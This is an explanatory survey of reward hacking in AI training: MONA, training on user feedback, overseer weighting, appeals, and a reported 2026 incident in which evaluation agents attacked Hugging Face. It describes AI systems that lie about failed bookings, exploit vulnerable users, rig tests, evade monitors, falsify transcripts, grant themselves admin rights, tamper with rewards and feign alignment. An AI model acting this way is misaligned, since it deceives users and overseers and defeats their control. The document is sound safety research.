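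*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the Markov decision process to cases where a person's reward function can change and the agent can influence the change. The value of an outcome can then depend on which reward function is used to judge it. Suppose a student wants to learn to write essays, but after months with an assistant prefers to have it write them. The assistant did harm according to the student's earlier preference, but did well according to the later one. The paper compares eight definitions of what an aligned agent should optimise in such cases, and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

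One solution, the safe-policy design of Everitt and colleagues, is to use the preferences the student would have had without the assistant's influence. But people also change their minds for good reasons. A student who learned from the assistant that an argument was wrong would presumably want their new opinion to count.

### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when an agent can influence the person giving it feedback. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training several times.

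Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic as a description of all users.

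In another setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed and users gave poor ratings if they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to travel, and users who no longer wanted a flight had no reason to complain that the booking had failed.

The chatbot could also target vulnerable people. In therapy-like conversations, some users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful desire, such as returning to drug use, while others rated honest advice more highly. Each conversation included some background on the user, and even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else.

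Ratings from the other 98% did not prevent this, because the chatbot could tell the two groups apart. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 1, other users rate it −1, and everyone rates honest advice 0. Encouraging every user would earn −0.96 on average, but encouraging only the vulnerable ones would earn 0.02, slightly more than the 0 for encouraging no one. Premise 2 has to hold in every situation the policy can distinguish, and here each kind of user is a different situation. A developer watching average satisfaction would hardly notice an increase of 0.02.

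Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect the change. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the chatbot's scores were no different from those of the original model. The researchers tried two remedies:

- They mixed examples from standard safety datasets into training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the test scores.
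- They used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings and led it to talk users out of travelling more often.

With the second remedy, as with the tampering detector in the block experiment, training moved towards behaviour the filter did not catch. Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

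The researchers used only simulated users and instructed them to reward the behaviour being studied. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such users exist, but doesn't measure how common they are. The same pattern appeared in the larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also small and dated by 2026 standards. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual annotator and can only learn tricks that work on most of them.

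Companies have since tried training on ratings from real users, with milder results than in the simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot partly to earn "Love Reactions", which users had often given to friendly farewells. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the reactions had a moderate weight in training, and to 2.8% at a high weight, where some replies repeated the word over and over.

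A team developing conversational models for a commercial product reports a similar problem in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026). Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and to skip helpful clarifying questions. A model that predicted these ratings therefore favoured flattery and long answers. The team now uses the predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers, and no longer as a direct reward. This case and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update both show that users' ratings can reward the wrong behaviour, but neither is evidence that a chatbot changed what its users wanted.

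### How persuasive current models are

An agent must be persuasive to talk people into giving it higher ratings. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this ability in four experiments with 6,923 people. Each participant exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence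 and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. But when the researchers limited the AI to about 50 words per message and made it wait about 90 seconds before replying, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Under these limits, it made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought they had been lied to.

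These findings are worrying for an overseer who relies on an agent's own account of its work, but the experiments did not test that situation. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, and it was not trained on participants' reactions, so the results don't show whether training for approval would teach an agent to persuade its overseer. Participants rated the strength of their partner's arguments and how much they had learned, but not whether the AI had done a task well. An overseer with a transcript can also check what an agent did, which may be easier than checking a claim about national policy mid-conversation.

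Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Persuasion might therefore affect later ratings less, but developers can rarely wait that long for ratings during training, and the study does not show how much of the effect would remain after a day or a week.

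Trainers could instead show the overseer the agent's actions and their results without its commentary. For a coding agent, this would remove most of the opportunity to persuade. But the overseer may need an explanation to recognise a subtle hack, so a separate critic would have to supply it. Removing the commentary would not work for a chatbot that gives advice, because the persuasive text is the work the overseer has to judge.

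## Hacks that take several steps

Suppose a coding agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer rates the tests as soon as they are finished, and the program's score is the share of the tests it passes. The overseer gives thorough tests 0.9 and easy tests 0.8. The agent's programs contain bugs, so they score 0.4 on thorough tests but 1.0 on easy ones.

| Tests the agent writes | Overseer's rating | Program's score | Total |
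|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The overseer ranks the easy tests below the thorough ones, and the program can be the same honest attempt with either set of tests. The overseer therefore rates no hacking step above its alternative. But ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward plus all the rewards that follow, so training reinforces the easy tests because the program is more likely to pass them.

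If the agent writes each kind of test half the time, the average total is 1.55, and the policy-gradient formula gives an update of +0.125 for easy tests and −0.125 for thorough ones. With the overseer's ratings alone, the updates would be −0.025 and +0.025. The argument that training removes a low-rated hack relies on each behaviour's update depending only on that behaviour's rating, but here the update to test-writing also depends on the program's score.

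The overseer could still prevent the hack by rating easy tests below 0.3, but choosing such a low rating requires knowing how much the tests will inflate the later score. Discounting later rewards helps only if the discount factor γ is below 1/6, and trainers normally set it close to 1.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define a multi-step hack as an undesired strategy with a high return that requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. They expect such hacks to be harder to detect than single-step ones because longer tasks allow more possible strategies, an early step can undermine the checks on later ones, and the agent can reach situations that no person understands.

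### Agents that circle for praise

An earlier form of the problem arose when people trained simple agents by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a goal and −0.5 for each step away. The trainer ranks the step towards the goal higher in every position. But an agent that paces back and forth gains 0.5 per round trip, while reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the rewards. Without discounting (γ = 1), pacing forever has an infinite return. With discounting, an agent one step from the goal still gets a higher return by turning back first if γ is above about 0.82.

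Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), call this the positive circuits problem. It is likely to be common because people tend to give more reward than punishment. In Knox and Stone's earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including some whose agents played Tetris very badly.

Knox and Stone trained new agents on 19 reward models learned from people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill, and varied the discount factor (γ). All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. The agents collected more predicted human reward as they got worse at the task. The researchers watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and all five were going round in circles.

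The original trainers had taught agents that maximised immediate reward, and might have rated differently if their agents had looked further ahead. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people each teach a simulated robot to cross a grid, with the robot using one of five discount factors. The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots learned to reach the goal. Trainers seemed to adapt, and one whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a loop of moves whose total reward was positive.

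Adding a constant to every rating makes no difference when an agent makes a single choice, but it matters when rewards add up over attempts of different lengths. Making every reward negative would encourage the robot to finish quickly. Knox and Stone rejected this option because they wanted a method that did not assume the task had a goal. They later found in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2015) that positive ratings could also cause trouble in tasks with no end, if the algorithm updated its estimates more often for situations near the agent's current one.

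The agents that optimised only immediate reward (γ = 0) performed best. The disadvantage is that the trainer's ratings then specify what to do at each step, but not a goal the agent could reach in its own way if, say, the usual route were blocked.

### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Its developers, at Google DeepMind, wanted agents that could still carry out long tasks without learning from later rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action in state *s* maximises

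$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(s')\bigr]$$

where *r* is the immediate reward and *v*(*s*′) is the average sum of rewards that the policy goes on to collect from the next state. MONA replaces the second term with the overseer's forecast:

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Both objectives take the future into account, but *v* reflects what happens after the action, and *r*<sup>A</sup> only what the overseer expects to happen.

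In practice, trainers let the agent finish the task, split the trajectory into single steps, and update the policy as if each step were its own episode. In the opening example, the program's score still trains the agent to write programs but no longer affects how it writes tests. The overseer doesn't need to know that easy tests will inflate the score later, and can even overrate easy tests by almost 0.1 without reinforcing them.

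Rating individual steps is not enough to prevent multi-step hacks if training still adds up the ratings. Developers often call this arrangement "process supervision." According to Farquhar and colleagues, it encourages a process that looks good at each step and also achieves a high final reward, which leaves room for hacks that the overseer can't detect.

The MONA paper states the method's effect as a theorem, using arrow diagrams like those of Everitt and colleagues. An agent has a control incentive over anything on a path from its action to a reward that training counts. In ordinary training, an action affects every later state and every later reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive over all those states and rewards. In MONA, the only paths that count lead through the action's immediate result to its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so the agent has no control incentive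 over anything later.

The agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for instance by misleading the overseer about where an action will lead. The theorem also doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. A policy could take the first step because that step happens to look good, or because the policy learned the hack elsewhere.

As a compromise, trainers can also give each action credit for rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead. A longer horizon usually allows both better performance and more hacking, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path and ends with a total of 91, while an agent that counts the first two takes the second path and ends with −91. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove a general relation between horizon and safety, partly because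 of cases like this.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In each of the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training passed the reward for the second step back to the first.

**Writing tests and code.** The agent, a small language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention coverage. The program's reward was the share of these tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. The agent was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

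After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, its test used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. This agent received less measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. These results held across ten random seeds, and both agents had tried the hack during training.

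Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, why MONA discouraged easy tests at all, since an easy test can be correct. Lindner thought the rater had probably given higher scores to more comprehensive tests, even though its instructions did not ask for them. The team had not tried a rater that judged only correctness. Such a rater would score the two kinds of test equally, so myopic training would not favour either. MONA therefore still needs an overseer who rates the first step of a hack at least slightly below honest work.

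**Assessing loan applications.** A model summarised a loan application, then used only that summary to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned a personal characteristic that should not affect the decision. The researchers built the data so that this characteristic predicted the rewarded answer. The ordinary agent learned to let it influence the decision without triggering the monitor. When the researchers changed only that characteristic in an application, the agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance barely changed, and it scored about as well as possible without using the characteristic.

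MONA still trained the second step to use whatever information the summary contained. Filan asked whether the agent could learn to pick up accidental traces of the characteristic. Lindner thought stronger training might produce this, especially when the agent needed only a single piece of information.

**Pushing boxes past a camera.** An agent on a small grid earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole. The agent could earn twice as much by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in two.

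The approval was a forecast of the reward that a well-behaved policy would later collect. Blocking the camera earned no extra approval, because a well-behaved policy would still push in only one box. An agent that optimised one step at a time learned the intended behaviour, while agents with longer horizons increasingly learned to block the camera. When blocking the view took more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons.

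Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to the approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to compensate for bad advice, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough to do the task and too short to discover the hack. Lindner pointed out that random noise is a fairly mild error. An overseer who systematically approved of preparations for a hack would be a bigger problem.

In another test, the researchers started with a policy that always hacked. Training with MONA stopped the hacking in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a hack the agent has already learned, as well as keep it from discovering one.

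### Approval calculated from outcomes

If the overseer improves its forecasts by observing what happens, its approval can still reward hacking. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a separate model that did not learn during training, let that model make the decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The trained agent could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it learned to write summaries that influenced the fixed model's decisions in the same improper way.

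In the coding example, suppose the overseer approves of tests according to how well a fixed programmer's code performs on them. Easy tests then earn 0.8 for quality plus 1.0 for the outcome, and thorough tests earn 0.9 plus 0.4. The totals are again 1.8 and 1.3, but the agent now receives the full amount at the first step. Training one step at a time no longer favours thorough tests, because the approval already includes the later reward.

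Farquhar and colleagues arrange ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Rejects plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| Uses a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
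| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing the hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Approves hacks that work in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. Feedback after simulated consequences reduced misleading advice in the experiments of Liang and colleagues, but it carries the risks listed in the later rows when a task has several steps.

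An overseer can also make this mistake without a simulator. Filan, drawing on a 2020 argument by Richard Ngo, described an overseer who is fooled by the outcome they imagine for a plan. Suppose an agent proposes a company structure that will make large profits through shady deals. An overseer who doesn't foresee the profits has no special reason to approve, and one who foresees both the profits and the deals will object. But an overseer who foresees only the profits may approve. Knowing more about the future can therefore make approval less safe if the overseer learns that a plan will succeed but not how.

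Lindner thought that a person who reasoned through the steps would rarely end up in that position, though he agreed that a prediction market might. Filan replied that people often approve of handing a task to something they can't follow in detail, such as another program or organisation. They may correctly predict that it will meet its target without knowing how.

### A small reproduction with a learned overseer

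In the box-pushing experiment, the approval came from a policy that the researchers had trained on the true objective, which real designers don't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced that policy with a learned overseer made of two classifiers. One predicted the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

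Heath also checked the original comparison, using the data that the MONA team had released:

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Approximate training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from the released data | 91.5% | 7.7% | 1,000,000 |
| MONA with accurate approval, from the released data | 0% | 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% | 1,500 |

The first two rows confirm what the released data contain, but they do not independently replicate the full training runs. The third row comes from a new pilot in which the agent mostly failed at the task. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might have produced the intended behaviour or brought hacking back.

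Most of the pilot's configurations had only one run, and its classifiers were very simple, including one that needed labelled examples of hacking to learn from. MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer can't detect, so even a better result with this overseer would not have tested the method's most important claim. The pilot mainly shows that much of the original experiment's success depended on accurate approval, and that the problem of producing such approval without a well-behaved policy to copy is still unsolved.

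### Good plans the overseer cannot foresee

The numbers in the opening example could also describe an excellent plan with an unusual first step. Suppose an agent wants to reorganise a program before adding a feature. The overseer rates this 0.8 and adding the feature directly 0.9, but reorganising first leads to a later score of 1.0 instead of 0.4. If the later scores are accurate, ordinary training correctly learns to reorganise first. MONA ignores later rewards, so it misses the better plan, just as it would avoid a hack with the same scores.

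Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Filan disagreed with the example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a panel of experts might have approved it. He thought some openings that Go programs have discovered were better examples, because people understand them only after seeing about ten more moves.

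How much performance MONA loses depends on how good the forecasts are. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would collect after each action, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert from every state, so it is optimal if the expert is. An agent can also surpass its overseer because people often recognise good ideas they would not have had. Lindner gave the example of research proposals, which he found much easier to evaluate than to come up with.

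None of the three experiments measured the loss from rejecting good surprises. In these experiments, ordinary training earned more measured reward, but the extra reward came from hacking. Filan suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass that player. This test would be useful because Go has an exact measure of success, so any gap between the program and one trained on wins would be a real loss in performance.

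Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also acknowledges that myopic training lowers performance. It expects the method to greatly reduce opportunities for reward hacking, though a very capable agent could still exploit approval. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the agents of 2025, which they considered too weak and too limited in their use to justify the loss in performance. They preferred to monitor such agents and correct hacks as they appeared. They proposed MONA for more capable agents that might learn to evade monitoring, and for cases where even a rare hidden failure would be unacceptable.

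### Judging whole attempts or single steps

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding experiment, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, and the researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long code. A flattering answer from a chatbot is also a single step. Lindner described standard RLHF as already "kind of MONA", because it usually optimises one response at a time, and it still produces sycophancy.

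If an overseer judges the whole attempt rather than each step, no later reward can outweigh the judgement. A person who saw ten copies of one trivial test next to a program that returned its input unchanged would probably rank that attempt last. Ordinary reinforcement learning on that ranking would discourage both steps. But the overseer has to understand how the steps fit together, and this gets harder as attempts get longer. If a hack spread over a day's work goes unnoticed, training reinforces every step of it.

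An overseer who judges single steps needs foresight. One who lacks it tends to underrate useful preparation, which makes the agent less capable but doesn't reinforce a hack. The dangerous mistake is to approve the first step of a hack because it looks useful. Someone reviewing tests before the program exists might avoid this mistake without suspecting a trick, just by judging ten identical tests to be worse than ten different ones.

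A step can be as short as one command or as long as a day's work. The overseer can easily see what one command does but may struggle to judge its value. The value of a day's work is clearer, but a complete hack could fit inside it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the longest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided the agent could not do unacceptable harm within it. Lindner suggested reviewing a research agent's approach after an hour instead of judging its final result after a day. Critics or other assistance could make longer steps safe, but only if the overseer can still recognise a hack that begins and ends within one step.

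## Other rewards and earlier training that shape the agent

Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug and can either report failure or overwrite the tests. An automatic check gives the overwrite 1 and the report 0. An overseer who reads the transcript rates the overwrite −1 and the report 0.2. The training reward is the check's score plus the overseer's rating multiplied by a weight *w*. The overwrite gets 1 − *w* and the report gets 0.2*w*, so training reinforces the overwrite unless *w* exceeds 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

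This overseer ranks the two behaviours correctly and sees everything the agent did. The argument fails at low weights because it requires the updates to depend only on the overseer's ratings.

### How much weight the overseer needs

In general, *w* times the gap between the overseer's two ratings has to exceed the gap between the two check results. The necessary weight is lower when the agent has some chance of repairing the bug. Suppose a repair earns 1 from both sources, and an honest agent tries the repair and reports any failure. If the repair succeeds with probability *p*, honest work earns more than the overwrite when

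$$w > \frac{1-p}{1.2+0.8p}$$

| Chance of an honest repair | Weight the overseer needs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.77 |
| 0% | 0.83 |

A weight chosen for typical tasks may therefore be too small for the hardest ones. The weight must be larger still if the overseer misses some hacks. If it misses 30% of overwrites and gives each of those a rating of 1, the weight needed on an impossible task doubles to 1.67. If it misses 60% or more, no weight is enough.

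Trainers could also let the overseer veto attempts instead of adding a rating, so that a flagged attempt earns nothing, whatever the check found. A flagged overwrite and an honest report would both earn 0, so the report would still need a small reward. With a reward of 0.2, reporting would earn more on average than overwriting as long as the overseer missed fewer than 20% of overwrites. A veto removes the need to choose a weight, but the agent loses the full reward for its work whenever the overseer wrongly flags it.

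### Tasks that no person judges

Developers can also have an overseer judge some tasks and an automatic check score the rest. Suppose the overseer judges a fraction *q* of the impossible tasks, and the agent can't tell which ones. On average, overwriting then earns 1 − 2*q* and reporting earns 0.2*q*, so overwriting earns more than reporting until the overseer judges about 45% of the impossible tasks.

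If the agent can tell the tasks apart, training favours honest reports where the overseer judges and overwrites where the check decides, so the overseer would have to judge every task. Telling them apart may be easy, since a chat conversation looks nothing like a software repository with a test suite. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned a subtler distinction, behaving well with most users and exploiting the 2% who rewarded exploitation.

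The argument therefore largely doesn't apply to an agent trained mostly on automatic checks. Its developers might all agree that overwriting tests is worse than admitting failure, but their opinion doesn't affect the training updates on those tasks. This matters because the vast majority of agent training relies on test suites, as the Qwen Team reported.

Developers also can't easily guarantee that every automatically scored task has an honest solution. In its August 2026 technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the scale of training make it difficult to ensure that the agent can solve each one as intended. Among other remedies, the company plans to add reward models for alignment throughout reinforcement learning. These would bring something like an overseer's judgement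 to tasks that now lack one, but whether they stop a particular hack would still depend on how they are combined with the reward for finishing the task.

### Knowledge that never reaches the reward

A reward can be incorrect because nobody knew that the behaviour was a hack, or because someone could have recognised it but training never used that knowledge. The essay that proposed a right of appeal for agents argues that the second cause explains much of what went wrong in the Hugging Face case.

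OpenAI's later tests support this. In preliminary experiments, it ran an automated reviewer, which normally checks commands that need special permission, on transcripts from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both findings are the company's own and concern a case it already understood, so they don't establish how well the same tools would detect an unfamiliar hack.

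Passing on existing knowledge would help less in the long run. According to the essay, a policy can make unlimited attempts and receive a score for each, while a reward model has only a limited number of human-labelled examples.

### Appeals and confessions

The agent may have some of the missing knowledge, and an appeal lets it pass this on. The essay proposes letting agents appeal against a faulty checker as well as an impossible task. A checker might reject a correct answer because it requires an undocumented format, or test for something that wasn't in the request. To discourage vague complaints, the proposal would require the agent to attach evidence that others can check, or ask the one question whose answer would let it continue.

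An agent that appeals too rarely is harder to correct. Planting impossible tasks may not be enough, because the agent might learn to recognise them and appeal only on those. The essay also suggests interrupting ordinary attempts at random and making the agent estimate its chance of winning an appeal. An agent that gives a high estimate but had chosen not to appeal would be penalised. To limit the influence of a persuasive appeal, one judge would first assess the task without reading the agent's case, and another would later compare that verdict with one reached after reading the case.

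One successful appeal could prevent hacking from being rewarded in every attempt at a task. Suppose trainers run 16 separate attempts at each task and withdraw the task from training if any appeal against it succeeds. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a valid appeal, the trainers would withdraw an impossible task about 81% of the time. The agent needs to appeal only occasionally for this to work, although training that rarely rewards appeals might eventually eliminate them.

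The essay combines appeals with confessions, a technique OpenAI has worked on. After an attempt, a separate phase rewards the agent for accurately reporting any hack it used. This reward must not reinforce the attempt, or the agent could learn to hack so that it has something to confess. Christiano's bonus for informative explanations has a similar problem, since it could encourage actions that leave a lot to explain.

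The agent would also estimate the probability that the checker had missed the hack. A high estimate would show trainers where the checker is weak. But because the same network also does the task, practice at predicting the checker's blind spots might make the agent better at exploiting them. An agent that hacks without confessing or getting caught would look honest, so the essay calls for occasional expensive audits of apparently clean attempts. The final judge can still be wrong, and the essay presents the design as a way to make hacking harder than honest work, not impossible.

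### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task specifies a vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a secret string. This was an evaluation, so it didn't update the agents' networks. Their behaviour came from dispositions they already had and the situation they were in.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

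Most of these agents had started with tasks they couldn't complete. According to OpenAI, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. That fits the earlier calculation that hacks gain their advantage on hard tasks. But agents with solvable tasks may have finished before they found the board, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of reward.

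The agents mainly wanted to find out how they would be scored. METR used an AI system to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail. When the AI system picked one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

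Agents had already worked out how to calculate the secret strings without exploiting the programs. They didn't rely on this because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check their transcripts for the intended method. Much of their work on the board was an attempt to deceive the scorer about their method. OpenAI had not set up the transcript check, so the calculated string would have passed.

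Expecting someone to read the transcript led these agents to look for ways to fake it, and did not make an honest report of failure more attractive to them. At least 20% showed clear interest in faking it, and about 7% falsified some recorded commands or outputs, in what appeared to be small tests. Their reasoning about falsification concerned the automatic scorer, and they rarely considered deceiving people.

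The agents also knew the attack was wrong. They often wrote that it was outside their task, and a few limited what they did for ethical reasons. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. These findings support the essay's claim that the relevant knowledge existed, but they also suggest that knowing a rule does little to stop an agent from breaking it if training has rewarded breaking similar ones.

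### What earlier training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the training runs that had contributed to the research model and found that similar behaviour had earned reward. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send the library inputs and observe the outputs. The agent found a way to access the library itself, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward.

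In another task, the agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set it. The agent explored the system, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time directly, which also earned reward. This case is harder to classify because the agent produced the requested result. OpenAI notes that finding a shortcut can be what a developer wants from an intelligent agent, so a simple rule against shortcuts would also punish good work.

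Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, the model also probed systems outside the task more often. OpenAI's account is plausible, since rewarding a behaviour should make it more frequent. But the company looked for these patterns after the incident, and its evidence is observational because it did not retrain the model without the rewarded hacks to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

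METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants such an investigation to answer, including whether specific training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's planned changes would address the cause.

How often the same model hacks can also depend heavily on its instructions. In OpenAI's later preliminary experiments with ExploitGym tasks, a model tried to compromise systems less than 1% as often when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. Training had made the behaviour possible. The evaluation's impossible tasks then gave the agents an opportunity to hack, and its sparse instructions gave them few reminders not to.

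### Hacks that no one rewarded

A policy's disposition is what it tends to do after training, including in situations that never came up in training. This tendency can differ from the behavior that training reinforced, even if every reward was correct.

In a well-known example, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was correct, and so was the agent's behaviour throughout training. Running right and seeking the coin produced the same actions and reward, so training couldn't favour either. An overseer who rates behaviour must likewise give equal ratings to any two policies that act identically in every training situation.

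The same can happen with coding. Suppose an agent learned earlier, from an automatic check, to mark difficult tests so that the test program skips them. Its developers then switch to an overseer who always ranks this last but judges only Python projects. Training removes the habit in Python, but the agent may keep it in other languages, because those attempts never receive a low rating. Some of the correction may carry over, since the same network handles all the languages, but the argument doesn't guarantee this.

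Agents can also apply a legitimate skill where it is unwanted. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool. Some agents then began leaving messages for one another in shared systems even when the tool was switched off, which OpenAI believes they generalised from their training with it. This behaviour seems to have begun without a rewarded hack, but later updates reinforced it.

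### From one hack to others

Some hacks are too specific to transfer to other environments, such as a sequence of moves that exploits one video game. But looking for the answer key is a simple strategy that earns reward in many environments, so a network that learns it in one may try it in another. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that recent evidence suggests reward hacking is highly generalisable.

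In an early experiment, reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of increasingly serious hacks, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist to conceal unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which they had never rewarded it for changing. The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts (0.14%), and in seven of these it also changed tests to hide the edit. A model without the training on hacks never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts.

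MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a much larger effect in more realistic training. They worked at Anthropic and proceeded in three steps:

1. They gave a pretrained language model information about particular hacks, through either synthetic documents or its instructions.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's own model training, chosen because these hacks worked there. One hack ended the test program early with the code that signals success.
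3. They tested it on tasks that had nothing to do with passing those tests.

At about the time the model learned to hack, its behaviour elsewhere worsened in ways the coding environments had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacks, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. In about half its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included plans to appear aligned while concealing other aims.

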